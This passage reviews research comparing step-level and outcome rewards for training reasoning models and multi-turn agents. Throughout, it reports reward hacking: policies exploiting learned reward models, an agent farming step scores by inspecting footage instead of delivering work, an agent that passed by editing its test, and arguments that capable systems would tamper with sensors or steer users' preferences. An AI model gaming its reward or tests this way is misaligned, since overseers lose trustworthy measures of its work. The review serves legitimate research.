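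Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities. Using the model to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, they solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

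These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large, while the process model's consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions chosen for labelling. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model trained on identical solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so their large process reward model acted as the judge. They compared three kinds of label:

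- the large model's judgement of each step;
- the large model's judgement of the whole solution;
- an automatic check of the final answer.

Step labels produced the best reward model at every training set size, and the automatic check produced the worst. Whole-solution labels from the large model did better than the automatic check because the large model can reject solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which the automatic check counts as successes. Step labels from the same model did better still because they show where a mistake is.

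Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's judgement of whole solutions the more relevant outcome baseline, because they think MATH may exaggerate the problem of lucky right answers. But that judgement depends on the reasoning, so it isn't strictly an outcome signal. A developer with only an answer key would have to rely on the automatic check, and step labels have a larger advantage over that check.

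"Let's Verify Step by Step" deliberately labelled steps only up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, step and outcome labels then give the same information, that everything is right. For an incorrect one, both show that a mistake exists, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Labelling later steps would have given step supervision a further advantage. The rule also keeps the human labelling effort similar for both methods, since a person without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

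Knowing where the error is helps most on hard problems. If nearly every solution contains an error, the reward model learns very little from one more "wrong" label, whereas a label on the first bad step identifies the error and shows that the earlier steps were correct.

### Reconciling the two papers

Final-answer error was similar under both signals in the 2022 paper, but step labels were clearly better in the 2023 paper. Lightman and colleagues attribute this apparent disagreement to scale. Their process reward model learned from about 75,000 labelled solutions, against 1,560 in the earlier work. In their small experiment, a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step supervision did better when both had the same amount of data.

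This is a plausible explanation of the final-answer results, although the newer study also used stronger models and harder problems. It doesn't explain the main 2022 comparison, which compared outcome-only training with imitation of human solutions and used no step labels. It also doesn't apply to trace error, because Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers.

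Lightman and colleagues also consider step supervision safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Step supervision performed better in their experiments, so they describe its alignment tax as negative. If that held generally, developers would have a commercial reason to choose the safer method.

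The experiments support a claim only about selecting from a fixed set of solutions. Better selection doesn't guarantee better training, because a policy in training can change its solutions to score higher with the reward model. The comparison also doesn't account for the cost of the labels. Lightman and colleagues say that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

### Reasoning models trained on answers alone

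In 2025, outcome signals produced much larger gains than either of these papers had reported. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using GRPO with 16 attempts per question. Fixed rules rewarded a correct final answer, or code that passed its tests, and gave additional credit for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The rules did not check whether the reasoning made sense.

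On AIME 2024, an American competition with numerical answers, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although training didn't directly reward these behaviors. R1-Zero also solved 95.9% of MATH-500, the test set that Lightman and colleagues had held out, with one attempt per problem. R1-Zero started from a far stronger model than theirs, so this result doesn't show that outcome signals are better than step signals.

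The starting model also matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will fail all 16 attempts only about 7% of the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their starting model had seen a great deal of written reasoning in its original training data, so outcome rewards could select and strengthen methods it could already use.

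Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek used no learned reward models, for outcomes or for steps, on reasoning tasks. They avoided them because they had found that policies exploit these models in large-scale training, and because retraining the models takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's early attempt to use process reward models. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and it concluded that a learned step reward inevitably leads to reward hacking.

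This is useful testimony from a team with a strong incentive to find whatever worked. However, the team did not publish a comparison of the two signals using the same model and budget. The AIME score also does not measure errors in the trace, because it depends only on the answer.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of more readable reasoning and a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. That reward applies to the reasoning as well as the final answer, and it slightly reduced performance.

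DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests without a checkable answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. Guo and colleagues found that longer training against the preference model could lead to reward hacking.

### Scoring whole proofs

Checking the final answer doesn't work for theorem proving, because the proof is itself the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

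The verifier at first had the same weakness as a solver trained on answers. Its reward depended on how closely its score matched an expert's, so it could earn full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if the faults it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues added a second judge that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. On held-out proofs, that judge's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. That judge also supplied part of the training reward, so its ratings may somewhat overstate the improvement.

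The proof-writing model then trained against the verifier. About three quarters of its reward came from the quality of the proof and the rest from assessing its own work honestly. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find errors.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the proofs. The system used a lot of computation at test time, starting with 64 proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times.

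The verifier gives each attempt a single reward, which doesn't directly help with credit assignment but does depend on every step of the argument. DeepSeek thus kept the single score of an outcome signal but changed what it measured, much as Lightman and colleagues had done with their whole-solution judge.

### Adding step checks to the reward

More recent experiments add step signals to reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues left out. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) does this with arithmetic problems generated from diagrams of how quantities depend on one another, so a program can check every step exactly. The researchers trained small models, with 100 million parameters, on problems of 2 to 10 operations, applied GRPO to problems of 11 to 14, and tested on problems of 15 to 20.

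A reward that combined the final answer with the share of correct steps raised first-attempt success on the hardest problems by 4–5%. Among the simple mixtures, a weight of 0.2 on the answer and 0.8 on the steps worked best. A stricter rule, which rewarded a correct answer only if every step was also correct, helped too.

Zhang and colleagues count a solution as successful only if its steps and its answer are both right. The step reward therefore trained the models directly for part of what the test measures, and the gain doesn't show how many more final answers were correct. It does show that accurate step checks can improve reasoning on problems longer than those in training, but few real tasks come with a program that can check every step.

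In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. They rewarded it for the share of its steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. They compared this reward with one for the final answer and with three mixtures of the two. In a separate test on 45 questions, they measured trace validity, meaning whether the reasoning was logically well formed.

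| Reward | Correct answers | Trace validity |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 0.56 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 0.60 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 |

In the paper's results, step-only training produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although according to the abstract it led to more valid reasoning. It also produced the longest solutions relative to the reference. This is nearly the opposite of the 2022 pattern, in which imitating human solutions improved the working and left the answers about the same.

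The step check probably explains much of this. It compares only numbers, so the face-mask solution would probably get full marks despite counting two days in a day. In GSM8K the last calculation usually gives the final answer, so the step reward partly overlaps with the outcome reward. Uesato and colleagues had tried a similar shortcut, labelling steps by their intermediate numbers, which gave a final-answer error of 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for human step labels.

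Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, so even the ten-point difference in accuracy needs to be replicated. The validity scores are less certain than that difference, since 0.22 and 0.40 correspond to about 10 and 18 solutions out of 45.

### When the step scores replace the answer

*VeriGate* tests what happens when a policy trains against a learned process reward model. One design replaces the answer check with the product of the step scores, the formula that Lightman and colleagues had used successfully to choose between solutions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% after ordinary GRPO. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged only about one point below ordinary GRPO across six tests.

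The smaller model had learned to exploit its reward model. The process reward model used in training gave its solutions an average score of 0.51, while a different one, not used in training, gave them 0.03. Many solutions had a neat step-by-step format but contained basic errors. A reward model can thus rank a fixed model's solutions well and still be a poor target for training.

*VeriGate* proposes using step scores more sparingly. If some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, the answer check alone determines the update. The process reward model supplies advantages for individual steps only if every attempt fails. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and one pass of ordinary GRPO through the data reduced that only to 39.9%.

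The paper reports average improvements over ordinary GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. Those figures average the relative gains on the six tests, so a small rise from a low base counts heavily. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. More than two thirds of the smaller model's total gain came from a single test.

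The improvement is therefore modest. Learned step scores helped on these tasks where the answer check gave no signal, but they did harm where they displaced that check. When *VeriGate* removed the restriction and used step scores on every problem, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 41.6% to 34.0%, below the 39.8% of ordinary GRPO.

### When checking the result checks every step

Formal proof removes much of the conflict between outcome and step-level signals. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A proof assistant accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules and from results already established, so an accepted proof can't reach a correct result through an invalid step.

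The agreement covers only validity, so a proof that passes may still contain valid steps that contribute nothing. A pass-or-fail result also gives little credit for partial success, because one bad inference at the end makes the whole proof fail. Ren and Xie proved that learning an all-success task like this one can take exponentially many attempts. The checker can reduce this problem by reporting where a proof fails, which provides a reliable step label without a human judge or a learned reward model.

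By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing such proofs in large numbers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as remarkably good at proving theorems, both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal languages. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Lean blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). OpenAI later retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

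Xena explains that a Lean check is important evidence, but that readers should run some tests before relying on code written by an AI. One reason is that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let an invalid proof through. Another is that the code may not state the paper's main theorem. Xena found this in around 38 of 290 cases, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and some of the formal versions may have been unfinished.

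So in training, someone other than the policy has to set the theorem statement. A policy that writes its own statement could earn the reward by proving an easier theorem, much as the hotel agent passed its test by editing the test. Lean would accept the proof because every step would be valid.

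## Training experiments on agents that act over many turns

No program can check most of what agents do the way a proof checker can locate the step at which a proof fails, so a developer who wants step signals usually has to ask another model to judge each turn. The result then depends on how the policy responds to that judge. Results have been mixed. Step scores helped in some experiments, but in one they did harm until the trainers phased them out, and in another an agent trained without them reached the top of a public leaderboard. Much of the difference seems to come from how the experimenters combined the step scores with the outcome and how many attempts they could run. Most of them trained small open models, of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, in simulated environments, and many trained each version only once.

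### A trailer editor trained four ways

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, taught a model with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, to edit film trailers. They built tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and used 716 tasks from 43 films for training and 81 tasks from the other six for testing. The tasks follow four stages of an editor's work:

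- Content Selection: pick the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer from a pool of candidates.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: choose the dialogue, place the music, decide how each shot joins the next and render the result, with the order and timing of the pictures already fixed.

Fine Cut takes by far the most turns. With a limit of 100 turns, the untrained model averaged 87 on Fine Cut and between 15 and 22 on the others. After training on outcomes alone, it averaged 65 on Fine Cut and 32 to 38 on the others.

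All scores run from 0 to 1. A program scores the first two task types against the released trailer. The Rough Cut score combines a program's score with ratings from a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Fine Cut score comes entirely from that model, which rates the finished edit partly against the released trailer and partly on its own merits.

The outcome-only version used GRPO with eight attempts per task. Two other versions added a step reward from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which voted three times on each turn. A vote was +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or real progress, 0 for routine work, and −1 for an error or proven repetition. The advantage of turn t in attempt i was

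A(i, t) = A_out(i) + λ × (r(i, t) − μ_t) / σ_t

A_out(i) is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, and r(i, t) is the average vote on the turn. The mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t are calculated over turn t of all the attempts at the same task, so an agent's twentieth turn is compared with the twentieth turns of the other attempts. The weight λ started at 0.5. One version kept it there for all 50 updates, and the other reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30. The fourth method, self-distillation, used no reward and had two variants.

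| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome and fixed step reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Outcome and decaying step reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Self-distillation from reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
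| Self-distillation from suggested actions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

(The figure of about 0.46 follows from the other scores in its row and the number of tasks of each type.)

On the three shorter task types, the outcome signal alone worked almost as well as the outcome signal combined with the decaying step reward, which raised the average score only from 0.559 to 0.568. On Fine Cut, the step reward raised the score from 0.201 to 0.293, a relative gain of 45%, although the judge still scored the edits poorly.

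Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefited because its attempts mix good and bad turns. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns good and 36% bad. On the other task types, good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one. An outcome signal reinforces or discourages all of an attempt's turns together, so it gives more turns the wrong signal on Fine Cut. The explanation is plausible, but the labels come from the same model that supplied the step reward. Fine Cut also involves a different kind of work and is scored differently from the other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

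Each version had only one training run, and the decaying run branched off from the fixed run at update 20. Zhao and colleagues evaluated each final model four times, which measures how much its attempts vary but not how a second training run would turn out. Fine Cut had only 26 test tasks, so the gain needs replication.

### How the step reward went wrong

With the fixed weight, step scores kept rising during training, but outcome scores fell after update 30. On the test tasks, the agent trained this way ran out of turns or space in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only agent. It made 166 tool calls per attempt instead of 52 and looked at 144 images instead of 84. It kept gathering evidence and often never delivered an edit. Its Content Selection score, 0.482, was well below the untrained model's and almost the same as the 0.478 an agent would get by submitting every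 candidate shot.

This is reward hacking, although many of the individual steps were probably sensible. An editor should look at a shot before using it, but each further look adds less and leaves fewer turns for editing. The judge's rules had no penalty for using up turns. The penalty for repetition applied only if the agent ran an identical command with the same result three turns in a row and the work was clearly redundant. An agent could avoid that penalty by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

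The formula may have made the problem worse, although Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Under the judge's rules, routine file operations score 0, and writing the final answer may count as one. Suppose that at turn 30, seven attempts inspect new footage and score +1, while the eighth writes its answer and scores 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the eighth attempt's step advantage is −2.47, or −1.24 after weighting. Unless its outcome advantage exceeds 1.24, training makes writing the answer at that point less likely.

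Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small disagreements count as much as large ones. If one of the eighth attempt's three votes had been 0 instead of +1, giving it a score of 0.67, its step advantage would still be −2.47.

Reducing the weight to zero corrected most of this. The agent with the decaying reward ran out of turns or space in 6.2% of attempts, but it still looked at 130 images per attempt and wrote longer reasoning than any other version. It seems to have learned to inspect its material from the step reward, and then to finish from the outcome reward. But Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run's training curves. To choose that point for a new task, a developer would have to watch outcome scores closely or let one run fail first.

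### Hints in place of scores

Self-distillation is the most detailed of the four signals because it provides a target for every token. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher and is given information that the student, the model being trained, doesn't get. The student attempts the task, and training moves its probability for each possible next token towards the teacher's.

Giving the teacher the reference answer hardly changed the student. Giving it a suggestion from Gemini 3.8 Flash about what to do next cut the student's overall score from 0.284 to 0.044. The student gave up after an average of 12 turns and wrote 59 characters of reasoning per turn instead of 644. One possible reason is that a teacher that already has a suggestion needs little reasoning, so the student learned to reason briefly without having a suggestion to follow. Zhao and colleagues did not establish the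 cause, but they found that the suggestions produced about 15 times as much disagreement between teacher and student as the reference answers did, and much larger updates. The self-distillation runs also used one attempt per task, while the others used eight.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had more success with hints by combining them with scores. After each action, a judge model reads what happened next, such as a user's reply or an error message. It scores the action +1, 0 or −1 and writes a short hint if this feedback contains a usable correction. The model with the hint then acts as teacher to the same model without it. To prevent large, erratic updates, Wang and colleagues pick the hint that keeps the teacher's likely next tokens closest to the student's, and they cap the influence of any single token.

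The experiments used simulated users with simple style preferences. For example, a student wanted homework without bold text or numbered lists, and a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. When three such users shared one agent, it learned their preferences in an average of 10.3 sessions with scores and hints combined, compared with 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone, over five trials. A judge can check such preferences from a single reply, so these results provide little evidence about long tasks.

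In a separate test, a tool-using agent had a milder version of the video editor's problem. When the outcome reward had too little influence, its responses grew longer throughout training. By the end, it ran out of space in 20% of cases with the cap and 50% without it.

### Step rewards that helped without decaying

Wang and colleagues also trained agents with step scores and no hints. For each turn, they added the judge's average vote to the outcome of the whole attempt, then compared these totals across attempts at the same turn number. A tool-using agent scored 0.25 on competition mathematics with both signals and 0.19 with the outcome alone. An agent that operates a computer through its screen scored 0.33 with both signals and 0.31 with the outcome alone, but they tested it on its training tasks. They cite an earlier system, RLAnything, as evidence that adding step scores consistently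 beats outcome-only training on screen-based, text-game and coding tasks.

They also kept the weight fixed, as in the failed video-editing run, but they added the signals before normalising them. This keeps the gap in outcome between a successful and a failed attempt large compared with a small difference in votes. The computer-using agent was also limited to 30 steps, which left less room for endless inspection. Neither difference is a proven explanation, because nobody has tried both formulas on the same task.

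Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, trained agents to analyse data. They built a process reward model called DataPRM, which can run its own code to check a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a mistake the agent can recover from and 0 to one it can't. For an attempt with T steps, the reward is

R = ½ × outcome + ½ × (sum of the T step scores) / T

Qiu and colleagues replace the last step's score with the outcome before taking the average. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way answered 78.7% of questions correctly on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench. It beat the same model trained on outcomes alone, whose reward stopped rising after about 200 updates as its choices became less varied.

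This formula gives every step in an attempt the same reward, so the policy can't learn from it which step was wrong. But it does help distinguish between attempts with the same outcome. If two attempts fail, the one with better steps gets a higher reward, and this difference gives GRPO a training signal.

DataPRM's formula also prevents step scores from outweighing the outcome. If the outcome is 0 or 1, a successful attempt gets at least ½ + 1/(2T), even if the judge rejects every earlier step, and a failed one gets at most ½ − 1/(2T), even if the judge approves them all. Every success therefore scores higher than every failure, and because the step scores are averaged, a longer attempt doesn't automatically score higher. In the video-editing formula, by contrast, a step score could outweigh the outcome at any turn. DataPRM's formula still leaves some room for reward hacking, since step scores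 alone decide the update when all attempts fail.

*ATTNSR* (2026) has no judge. It uses the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of the text. Starting from the last step, it traces which earlier steps the model drew on and gives step k an extra reward of

s_k = 0.25 × C × (R − R̄) × p_k

R is the outcome and R̄ is a running average of recent outcomes. The shares p_k add up to 1, and C is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the attention pattern is weak or inconsistent. All the earlier steps in an attempt get a positive reward if it does better than average and a negative one if it does worse. The extra rewards total at most 0.25 in size, and padding an attempt with more steps doesn't raise that limit.

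In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 250 of 274 test tasks after ordinary training and 266 with the attention reward. With a simpler rule that gave more credit to later steps, it solved 253. With a version of TARL, which uses a language model to judge each turn, it solved 265, so the attention reward did about as well as a judge in this test.

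Elsewhere, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9% on simulated science experiments and from 40.2% to 41.0% on online shopping, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each method had only one training run. Shopping attempts averaged only about six steps, which may explain why better credit assignment made little difference there.

Attention shows which steps the model drew on, but not whether they helped. If a successful attempt contains a bad step that the model referred to often, the method would reward that step. In the hotel repair, the edited test would also get a share of the reward.

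### When more attempts are enough

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome-only training often looks weak because trainers make too few attempts at each task. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns and a program then tests the final state. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures, as GRPO needs with a pass-or-fail reward, is

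1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with p = 0.05, that chance is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues therefore used 32 attempts per task and kept the hardest tasks in training. They also made a single update from each batch of attempts and added a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average success on the standard test tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%, with the same limits on turns and text before and after. With higher limits at test time, the trained agent scored 86.9% and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same approach, with 16 attempts per task, raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, the video editor's base model, from 31.3% to 47.9% on a test of real software repairs.

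Pu and colleagues then retrained the AppWorld agent with one setting changed at a time:

| Change | Effect on average success |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of attempts | −17.4 points |
| 8 attempts per task | −16.4 points |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 points |
| No tasks from the hardest level | −6.0 points |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | −1.8 points |

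Each of these results comes from one run. The run with 8 attempts per task also had a quarter as many attempts overall, so the loss isn't due solely to the mix of successes and failures in each group.

These results show that outcome-only training can work well, but they don't rule out a benefit from adding step signals. Partial credit for passing some of the tests is still an outcome signal, because it depends only on the final state. Pu and colleagues did not train their own agent with step rewards. Published methods with step-level credit have scored lower on AppWorld, but they started from different models.

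The training budgets also differed greatly. Pu and colleagues' agent made about 259,000 attempts at 90 tasks (2,880 per update for 90 updates), while Zhao and colleagues' outcome-only agent made about 6,400 attempts at 716 tasks (128 per update for 50 updates). So the two results don't necessarily conflict, since outcome-only training could be enough with the first budget and fall short with the second.

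More attempts may address a different problem in Fine Cut than in AppWorld. AppWorld tasks are scored pass or fail, so the attempts in many groups all get the same score. Fine Cut scores are graded, so ties should be rarer, and the main difficulty may be working out which of 65 turns improved an edit. Extra attempts help with that too, because they average out accidental differences, but each one requires the agent to inspect footage and render a video. Developers with a fast simulator can run many more attempts than those whose agents make real phone calls.

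### Rules that penalise the path

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider agents that make such calls. A successful call can still break a rule, for example by contacting someone who has refused contact or by skipping a required identity check. An outcome reward can't teach the agent to obey these rules, because breaking them often makes success more likely.

Li and Shi keep the outcome reward and add signals from fixed rules that a program checks at every action. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty, and one that fulfils a requirement gets a credit. They argue that environments can often detect a bad move with little computation, even when they can't determine whether a permitted move is making progress.

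To explain when an added signal helps, they use the spread of rewards within a group. If the total reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome and Φ the path signal, then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, Var(O) and the covariance are zero, so the agent can learn from the group only if the path signal differs between attempts. Rule violations usually provide that difference early in training, because some attempts break a rule and others don't.

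In simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone broke a rule in nearly every episode. The combined reward brought violations close to zero and kept success high. On a test with real computer commands, the penalty reduced harmful actions from an average of 3.7 to 0.7 per episode across five training runs. Success was low both with the penalty (about 10%) and without it (12%), so it is unclear whether a more capable agent would keep its success rate. The penalised agent remained active, issuing about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4 for the other agent.

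An agent trained only with a penalty for breaking rules learns to do nothing, because doing nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap, and in their test, success fell to zero in every run without an outcome reward. They recommend penalising only specific forbidden actions, never a lack of progress. They also reward the agent for taking the permitted alternative and show it a few compliant examples at the start.

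The same approach can reward progress where a program can measure it. In theorem proving, Li and Shi gave credit each time the number of unproved goals fell. A 4-billion-parameter model then reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 for outcome-only training, but both ended at about 100%. In software repair, they gave credit for each hidden test that passed, but this had no effect because no attempt passed any of the tests.

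### Who gets the last word

Except for the attention method, these formulas can reward a policy for good-looking steps in a failed attempt. A stricter design uses the outcome to determine whether an attempt gets positive or negative credit, and uses judgements of the steps only to withhold credit in successful attempts. An agent can't benefit from scoring well with the step judge unless it also finishes the task. In the hotel repair, a rule against editing tests would cancel the reward for step 5 but would not reward a failed attempt for leaving the tests alone. Li and Shi's method does not fully follow this design, because it also gives credits in failed attempts.

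*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report by Shanghai AI Laboratory on its scientific models, applies a similar idea to the length of reasoning. If enough attempts at a question succeed, training gives less credit to longer successes and more to shorter ones. Failed attempts keep their original advantage, to avoid reducing exploration on questions the model can't yet answer.

Suppose two successes each have an advantage of 1 and the longer one gets half the weight of the shorter. The method rescales the weights to keep the total credit the same, so the longer success gets an advantage of 0.67 and the shorter gets 1.33. Both are still reinforced. In a test on a 35-billion-parameter model, the method made answers much shorter and left rewards about the same.

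Withholding credit from failed attempts adds no information when every attempt in a group fails. *VeriGate* found step scores useful for such groups in mathematics, and Li and Shi's penalties also have much of their effect in groups where every attempt fails. A developer therefore has to choose between learning from failed attempts and making the step judge harder to exploit.

Another approach is to compare actions taken from the same state. *ATTNSR* describes one such method, GiGPO, which groups steps from different attempts when their states match. Suppose four attempts at the hotel repair all reach the point where the original code is restored. Two then examine the calendar code and succeed, and two return to the rounding code and fail. With outcomes of 1, 1, 0 and 0, GRPO's formula gives +1 to examining the calendar code and −1 to returning to the rounding code, whatever the agents did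 earlier. This method works without a step judge, provided that different attempts reach matching states.

Plain GRPO already makes such comparisons when attempts begin with identical text, as Sullivan and Koller showed. Grouping by state extends them to attempts that reach the same point by different routes. This grouping is easiest in a simulation with a limited number of rooms or web pages. Wang and colleagues found that states in real settings such as a computer terminal are hard to group, so they compare actions with the same turn number, as the video-editing study did. This comparison is much less precise, since one agent may be finishing at turn 30 while another is still reading its instructions.

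### Preferences between whole attempts and single steps

A trainer who has only preferences between whole attempts can still derive step rewards from them. DPO's expression for the reward, β log (π(y) / π₀(y)), also applies to an agent's attempt. The probability of the attempt is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's part is the same for both policies and cancels, which leaves, apart from the usual term for the task, a sum over the agent's steps:

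R(τ) = β log (π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)) + β log (π(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂)) + …

If the environment responds predictably, the terms for each step add up to the reward for the whole attempt; otherwise, luck also affects the total. After training π on trajectory preferences, a developer can use each term as the reward for its step. Li and Shi mention a similar method by Liu and colleagues (2025), which derives a step reward model from trajectory preferences. Like the fitted rewards in Jia and colleagues' theorem, the terms can still be inaccurate for individual steps.

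Crayotter, another video-editing agent, works with larger units. Zhao and colleagues describe a method that ranks finished videos made for the same task and assigns credit to segments, each a run of consecutive edits from one stage of the work. The judge only has to compare videos, which is much easier than deciding whether an individual tool call was a good choice.

The alternative is to collect preferences between single steps, as Agentic-DPO does. DPO's formula gives a reason to expect a model to learn more per update from such pairs. For a pair of whole attempts, DPO multiplies the update for every step by the same factor, σ(−m), where m is the gap between the two attempts' rewards. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when m = 0.

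Suppose two attempts differ at 40 steps and only one of the differences matters. If training widens the gap by 0.1 at each of the other 39, m reaches 3.9 and the factor falls to 0.02. Learning from this pair almost stops, even if the policy hasn't changed at the step that matters. When a pair compares single steps, only those two actions affect the gap, so irrelevant differences at other steps can't lower the factor.

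But step preferences can lead an agent to repeat the video editor's mistake. A judge choosing between inspecting another shot and delivering the edit may prefer inspection every time because it looks more careful. Comparing whole attempts would expose the problem, because an attempt that delivers an edit beats one that runs out of turns. Verified Critical Step Optimization avoids the problem by testing each preferred step with a rollout.

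A fair test would train one model on trajectory pairs and another on step pairs, using the same attempts and the same amount of judging time. Zhao, Pu, Wang and their colleagues all trained on scores instead of pairs, so their experiments can't show which kind of pair an agent would learn more from.

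## Evidence on shortcuts that earn the reward

Step scores led the video editor to keep inspecting footage, even though researchers first proposed step signals partly to prevent shortcuts. Experiments support that idea only if a step earns nothing from what happens after it. In the main experiment, adding step scores to an ordinary outcome reward did not stop agents from learning shortcuts.

### Why judging steps might help

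Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for step signals in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for two reasons. First, for some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, nobody can collect outcomes to train on. Second, where outcomes are available, an AI system trained on them will eventually have an incentive to game the measurement. Trainers can score only whether a result seems good, so if tampering with a sensor is an easier way to raise the score than doing the work, a sufficiently capable system will end up tampering.

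Stuhlmüller and Byun's alternative is to trust a result because of the process that produced it. *The spectrum*, the version of their essay on Ought's site, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not seen similar telescopes succeed, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun also admit that training a whole system on its final results almost always does better on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already overtaken more structured ones.

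Uesato and colleagues applied the argument to tampering. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction, as in their earlier example, could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, an action that changes their preferences may still raise later ratings, but it gets no credit for them in training. Training therefore would not favour influencing users, though the assistant might still do so.

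The drawback of this protection is that the judge has to understand the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can score a finished layout by its power consumption and area, but judging the individual design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge. Step training will probably miss a good layout that outcome training would have found by a method no expert understands.

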